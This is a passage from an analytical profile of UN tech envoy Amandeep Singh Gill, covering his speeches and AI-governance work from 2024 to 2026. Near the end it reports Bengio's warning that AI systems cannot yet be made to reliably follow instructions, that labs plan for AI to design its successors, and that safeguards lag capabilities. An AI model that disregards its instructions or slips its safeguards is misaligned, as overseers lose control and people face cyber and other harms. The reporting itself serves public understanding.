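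Closer cooperation probably would not speed up the development of standards. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, said that his organisation works by consensus, with one vote for each member, and cannot risk breaking things. Kathleen Kramer, president of the engineering association IEEE, said that one of its projects had 300 collaborators for the first draft and about 2,000 later. Bringing in social scientists and more organisations should improve the standards, but it will probably also slow their development. Gill did not say whether he would put quality or speed first.

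When Jamoussi asked whether the database would be useful, Gill said he might not answer directly. He warned against centralising the work, "because it's an emerging field, and we don't know all the directions yet". He said standards bodies should connect their work to the planned Scientific Panel and the UN dialogue on AI. He did not ask for his office to write or approve standards, consistent with what he told KennyBirch in 2022.

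Digital Watch's summary of the panel credits Gill with citing specific articles of the Compact and an ITU resolution, but in the transcript Jamoussi cited them.

### Capacity building and the digital economy

A day earlier, Gill had spoken at a WSIS session on making the digital economy more inclusive, moderated by Isabel de Sola of his office. He argued that AI works best where it grows out of a broad digital economy. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), he said the United States and China deploy it successfully because "those seeds are falling on fertile land". He concluded that other countries should not enter "a blind race" to match the number of chips held by OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

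He suggested an order for building up a digital economy:

- Governments first invest in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that many services can use, such as digital identity and payments.
- They add rules for data, and invest in skills and cybersecurity.
- E-commerce and government services provide early uses, with companies leading in some areas and governments in others.
- Health and agriculture need both to work together.

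Gill expected useful AI products to follow once enough data flowed through these systems. He thought generative AI might make the technology easier to adopt, even as it became harder to develop.

Ciyong Zou of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, was more hopeful about shortcuts, saying AI can help developing countries "leapfrog entire infrastructural stages". Gill's order seems safer for countries where few people are online. Mattie Yeta of the consultancy CGI told the session that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones. But a country that follows Gill's advice may depend for years on models from a few foreign companies, a concentration of power he has often warned about. Nobody asked him about this problem in the session, which consisted of short presentations.

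He has also proposed a global AI fund to connect expertise and resources, according to a summary in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI for Good* (2026). He said capacity building must be a shared global effort. The Advisory Body and Guterres have also proposed such a fund.

### The Compact and the twenty-year review of WSIS

The argument from the 2022 town halls returned during the WSIS review. At the IGF in Oslo in June 2025, participants disagreed about whether WSIS should remain the overarching framework or run in parallel with the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *High Level Session 5 Charting the Path Forward for the WSis+20 Review*. In Geneva the next month, Thomas Schneider chaired a session on how to combine the two without duplication. The ambassadors leading the review, Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, attended to listen. The UN Department of Economic and Social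 Affairs (UN DESA) has published a transcript.

Before Gill spoke, Angel González Sanz, representing the secretariat of the UN commission that follows up WSIS, described the commission's two years of consultations. He reported a clear consensus that governments should carry out the Compact through existing WSIS mechanisms. Participants wanted to strengthen the WSIS Forum and the IGF "rather than creating parallel mechanisms". They also proposed that UN agencies write a joint plan for both processes.

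Gill replied that the Compact's negotiators had tried hard to avoid duplication. They endorsed the WSIS principles at the start of the text, relied on existing forums and discouraged extra reporting. He co-chairs a UN working group on digital technologies with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, to bring the New York and Geneva parts of the UN together. He said the group has a time limit so that it will not become "a self-perpetuating mechanism".

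Gill defended the new work on AI and data governance as "necessary additionalities". He argued that these issues need more involvement from governments because they affect security, human rights and development all at once. He recalled the old dispute over "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis summit's phrase for giving governments an equal role in international internet policy. In his view, the UN had moved on to "digital cooperation", which gives governments more ways to take part while keeping the multistakeholder approach.

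This was better than his 2022 answer, because he explained what the new processes add and no longer claimed that there was no risk. It also confirmed part of what people like Peake feared, since what the processes add is mostly for governments. That may be justified for AI, because only governments can pass laws on it. But it means that even if the IGF is preserved as promised and civil society keeps its full role there, governments could make the important decisions on AI somewhere else.

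The other speakers also opposed duplication but disagreed about where it might come from. Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission said the WSIS review must not set up frameworks or institutions that overlap with existing UN work on AI and data. He proposed roadmaps that would build the Compact's principles into the WSIS action lines. Cynthia Lesufi of South Africa, who chairs the ITU's working group on WSIS, wanted to carry out the Compact through WSIS, without a separate framework.

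Tawfik Jelassi of UNESCO said that member states had told the UN agencies to organise themselves better. He favoured a hybrid of state-led and multistakeholder governance, because only states have the legitimacy to set norms but other groups bring wider experience. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, also wanted to use what WSIS had already built, though he acknowledged that the Compact went further on AI and data. He warned that letting civil society speak for a few minutes does not make a meeting multistakeholder.

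Most of these speakers had an interest in the answer. The ITU and UNESCO run much of the WSIS work and would lose influence if it moved to New York, while Gill's office exists largely to support the Compact. That doesn't make them wrong, but they gave up little by generally agreeing on "complementarity". Schneider said at the end that everyone was willing to align, but that how to do it was "probably more tricky".

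Gill had asked governments to strengthen the IGF in the review and not to weaken the Compact's language. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum, after twenty years of temporary mandates.

The new AI process has also moved closer to the old ones. IISD reports that the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, in the same week as the WSIS Forum and AI for Good. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated it jointly, according to Bogdan-Martin's *Together for AI for Good* (2026). Helping to run the new meeting probably eases the agencies' worries about duplication. The arrangement does less for groups outside government, which have no vote on whether the meeting continues.

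## Speeches and briefings to governments and the public, 2024 to 2026

### Explaining the Compact

On 23 September 2024, a day after member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, Gill gave the closing remarks at a session on digital cooperation at the UN's Summit of the Future. He told member states what he thought they had achieved. The presidents of Estonia and the Maldives chaired the session. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *(Interactive Dialogue 3) Summit of the Future*.

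Gill said the Global Digital Compact was the first comprehensive agreement on digital cooperation, because it covers everything from internet connections to AI. He expected it to make institutions work together across regions and sectors. He also called it a breakthrough in "bending technology in the public interest", because it supports open-source tools and shared digital infrastructure. He said countries can act together where companies have no reason to, and described this as "market shaping", not "anti-market".

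Governments usually shape markets by spending money or making rules, and the Compact does little of either. It is not binding, and for AI capacity building it provides only for a report on funding options, which Gill presented as an innovation. Earlier, the Council of Europe's representative had urged all countries to join its new AI convention, which binds the states that ratify it. A speaker for the Institute for Consumer Protection had called the Compact a starting point and asked for regulation that would make companies accountable. Gill did not respond to either speaker.

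Two days earlier, he spoke briefly at a public event before the summit. According to Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), he warned against retreating into silos, because nobody can deal with AI without also dealing with data and connectivity. He asked policymakers to be humble about how well they understand technology, and to "listen more than we speak".

The UN has struggled to follow the advice about silos. In July 2026, a UNESCO official presented a survey that counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87 of them, about one in seven, involved more than one entity, according to UN Transcripts' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

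### Introducing the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 25 September 2025, five months after Gill's speech at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit in New Delhi, the General Assembly held a high-level meeting to launch the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Gill explained the two new bodies to UN News, and Global Issues carried the article as *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025).

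"AI's impact is global, but its governance is not," he said. The Global Dialogue would bring all 193 member states into discussions of AI governance for the first time, and the Scientific Panel would "narrow the cone of uncertainty" around AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. The phrase comes from storm forecasting, where a widening cone on the map shows the paths a hurricane might take. It suits the panel, which, like a forecaster, may assess evidence but not prescribe policy.

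A yearly report may be too slow to narrow it much. At the 2024 event, James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the High-level Advisory Body on AI, said that a scientific panel would have to work in real time. He contrasted this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, whose reports he thought came out about every seven years. The yearly schedule the Assembly chose falls between the two.

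Gill also called the two bodies "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance", a large claim given that neither can bind anyone. In the spring of 2026, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that he described the Global Dialogue more modestly, as a "dialogue of dialogues" in which governments and experts exchange knowledge. That description is closer to what the Assembly created, and it also reassures people who fear that the UN is duplicating existing forums.

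He also presented the new bodies to civil society. At the 2025 Digital Citizen Summit in Hyderabad, he and participants discussed how grassroots groups could be represented in global forums, according to the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *United Nations Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

### Science and policy in New Delhi

Gill spoke several times in one week at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The best-documented of these appearances was a session he moderated on 20 February about the role of science in AI governance. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026) contains a summary and a transcript. The summary attributes the line "We cannot govern what we do not understand" to Gill, but in the transcript the host, science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, says it first and Gill repeats the idea later.

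As moderator, Gill mostly asked questions. He suggested that science and policy form a loop in which research produces evidence, evidence informs policy, and policy raises new research questions. His guests identified weaknesses at every stage of the loop.

Soumya Swaminathan, chief scientist of the World Health Organization during the COVID-19 pandemic, said her staff had to review a couple of hundred publications a day. Some of their recommendations suited rich countries but not poor ones, and she thought critics were right to complain. She also said that policy sometimes has to come before the evidence, as long as governments change it when the evidence arrives.

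Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a member of the Scientific Panel, said that most accounts of how AI affects children and people under stress come from the West, so India cannot tell whether they apply to its own people. When Gill pressed him for a quick example of AI measurably affecting the Sustainable Development Goals, Ravindran chose education. In a preliminary study, students who used AI more benefited more from it, but he didn't know whether using it more helped them or whether those it helped kept using it.

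This answer was awkward for the UN because Gill has often said that AI can speed up progress on the goals, and Guterres had told the same session that it could become a "reliable engine" for them. If a member of the Scientific Panel has to improvise an example and it turns out to be inconclusive, the evidence for that promise is still thin.

Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for AI, said forecasts matter because governments should consider a basic income if AI will end most jobs, but spend on training if it will change most jobs. In an earlier interview with the Indian news agency ANI, which Asianet Newsable published on 17 February, Gill said he expected employment to fall in some sectors and that software was already affected. He wanted retraining, a safety net and a new look at the "social contract" between employers and employees. These measures address both of Bouverot's possibilities, but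 a government with a limited budget would still need to know which is more likely.

### The "K-shaped" economy and the global fund

Two of Gill's memorable phrases from New Delhi are less well documented. Boston Global Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he warned of a "K-shaped" AI economy and a "second great divergence" between North and South. In a K-shaped economy, some people's fortunes rise while others' fall, like the arms of the letter. Historians use "great divergence" for the period when industrial Europe pulled far ahead of Asia.

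Boston Global Forum, a non-profit that gave Gill an award in 2022, does not say in which session he used these phrases, and neither appears in the transcript of the science session. The ideas are probably his, since they match what he told other interviewers that month, but the exact wording is uncertain. The same applies to its report that he called AI systems "idiot-savants", which are good at spotting patterns but lack real understanding. Bengio made a similar point at the science session when he said that AI surpasses most people on some measures and performs like a six-year-old on others. But he also stressed how quickly its abilities are growing, so a label that emphasises what AI can't do will soon be out of date.

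Other speakers at the summit described how a divergence might happen. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, said that India supplies about a third of the data that global companies use to refine their language models, and that those companies may sell the models back at high prices. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that a ChatGPT subscription of about $20 a month is expensive for many Kenyans. Gill was on the same panel, and Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that countries need inclusive coordination to prevent gaps in accountability.

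Cheaper subscriptions would help with Thigo's problem but not with Kant's, which is about who owns the models and keeps the profits. The steps Gill suggested to ANI would address ownership only gradually. Countries would begin with data in local languages, train people to adapt open-source models, and then secure computing power and energy. He thought they could work on their own large models at the same time, but that models with 50 to 70 billion parameters were the most relevant. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and the largest models have many times more than that.

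According to the Boston Global Forum, he also wanted small models that run on inexpensive devices. These would have to be different models, because one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the common precision of two bytes per parameter, far more than a cheap phone has. Compression would not reduce this enough. Most users would have to reach a model that large through a data centre, so a poor country would need reliable electricity and internet connections as well as the model itself.

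To help pay for this, Gill promoted a global AI fund of up to $3 billion for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of being left behind. Boston Global Forum says he proposed the fund, but he credits Guterres in the ANI interview, which is the better evidence. He hoped that governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute.

The $3 billion comes to about $33 million each if divided equally among 90 countries. That could pay for a lot of training and data collection, but not for much computing power by the standards of the big AI companies. The fund makes more sense if countries share facilities. Gill also promoted a network of AI capacity-building centres, led by India and 14 other countries. At the Global Dialogue in July, a Senegalese academic who helped set up the network said it connects existing centres and that money alone cannot build capacity.

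### The Seattle keynote

On 15 May 2026 Gill gave a keynote by Zoom to an Ethics and Tech conference at Seattle University. GeekWire (2026), a local technology news site, reported it with short quotations, so some of his reasoning and caveats may be missing from the report.

Speaking in the home region of Amazon and Microsoft, Gill criticised an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes. GeekWire illustrated this with GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It reported that companies are building clusters with millions of them, while researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 for training models on local-language data. In Boston Global Forum's account of his remarks in New Delhi, Gill said that the whole continent had fewer than 1,000 GPUs. Both versions describe an enormous gap, but GeekWire's narrower claim is more plausible because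 a full count would include chips that companies and universities use for other purposes.

Gill also warned that AI's demand for energy already threatens national net-zero targets, and that its use of water and minerals and its discarded hardware disproportionately burden low-income countries. He called AI "a potential solution and a stressor", because it could also improve electricity grids and speed up research on batteries and fusion. Unlike most of these benefits, the harms are certain and immediate. GeekWire reports that the UN is studying how to make the transition fair, but mentions no specific remedy.

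Efficiency gains may reduce AI's energy use less than Gill has suggested. He said in New Delhi, citing Ananthaswamy, that a 0.01% improvement in matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of AI's computing, would have huge implications for energy use. Such an improvement would save at most one unit of energy in 10,000, and growing demand would quickly cancel out that saving.

On war, he said AI risks "lowering the threshold of conflict", making it unclear who is accountable under humanitarian law, and putting countries on "escalation ladders that we cannot control". An escalation ladder is a series of steps in which each side responds to the other with stronger action. If machines recommend or carry out the responses, leaders may have too little time to stop the escalation. Gill used to work in this field, and this is one of his more convincing warnings, but the subject is outside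 both new bodies' mandates.

### Mythos, sovereignty and the American objection

To show why AI needs international governance, Gill pointed to the worldwide response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from broad public release because of cybersecurity concerns. The example is a good one, because countries everywhere run the same software, and a model that finds weaknesses in that software puts all of them at risk. Bengio made a similar point to the General Assembly in June, saying that the most advanced systems now allow non-experts to launch cyberattacks.

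But Gill also called AI governance a "sovereign decision" and said that the UN won't tell countries how to regulate. An American company decided who could use the Mythos model, and none of the UN's new bodies would have allowed another country to demand access or a safety test. Governments could ask the Scientific Panel about such models and discuss them at the Global Dialogue, which would help them prepare for the next case but wouldn't give them any say in it.

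Gill's emphasis on sovereignty is also relevant to the main political objection to his work. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the two bodies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. The United States took the same position in its vote against the Scientific Panel's members and in President Trump's speech to the General Assembly a year later.

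Neither of the two bodies controls anything, so the objection overstates their power. It is easier to understand as a concern about what they might lead to. The "common understandings" that governments will seek in 2027 could become part of technical standards or of foreign laws that American companies have to obey.

Gill does not appear to have answered Kratsios or Trump directly. His closest reply is the phrase "sovereign decision", which answers the charge of central control but doesn't give Washington a reason to take part. A stronger answer would be that the United States also gains when other countries can recognise a dangerous system and defend themselves against it. Mythos would have been a good example.

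### A "relatively minor" risk?

In Seattle, Gill called AI a "relatively minor risk" at present but warned that it could become a "systemic risk". According to GeekWire, he said it could soon get past cybersecurity defences, speed up armed conflict and destroy trust through deepfakes and misinformation. The quotation is too short to show whether "minor" refers to the harm AI has done so far or to the danger it already poses.

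The Scientific Panel published its Preliminary Report about six weeks later. Its co-chairs had described it to the General Assembly on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of that meeting. Gill did not give the briefing or the replies at the end. Ressa said that the text was more moderate because 40 people had to agree on it, so governments should read it as the minimum of what worried the experts.

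Bengio told delegates that the report discusses AI agents, systems that make decisions and carry out tasks with little supervision. He said that companies want agents because they save labour, but that an agent saves very little if a human has to check it every few minutes. He added that scientists do not yet know how to make sure such systems follow instructions, and that the leading companies plan to have AI design its own successors.

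ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) cites the report's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) lists other risks from the report, including weaknesses in cybersecurity, environmental harm, deepfakes, threats to democratic institutions and the concentration of AI in a few hands. The report's findings also include benefits in health care, education, farming and science, but only for countries that invest in infrastructure and skills.

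Gill's statement for the opening of the Global Dialogue on 6 July did not discuss these findings. He called the day "a turning point" because the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were coming together for the first time. A CUTS International bulletin paraphrases him as saying that AI governance must be a continuing process based on evidence, but it lists different co-chairs than the ITU does. At the close the next day, the moderator called him to the podium with other UN officials, but only the two co-chairs seem to have given speeches.

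One of them, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said in summarizing the report that AI was already harming people, including children, and that governments should not wait for certainty before acting. That is hard to reconcile with "minor" if Gill meant the harm so far. If he was comparing AI with war or climate change, the report doesn't contradict him, because safeguards can fall behind while the total damage is still limited. He and the experts largely agree on where AI is heading.

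Gill works for governments, and the great deal of attention he gives to capacity building may also reflect his audience. The ITU reports that in written submissions before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

If "relatively minor" referred to the danger AI already poses, Bengio's briefing is evidence against that description. His warnings don't show that agents have caused systemic damage, but scientists do not yet know how to make AI reliably follow its instructions, and it already lets non-experts launch cyberattacks.
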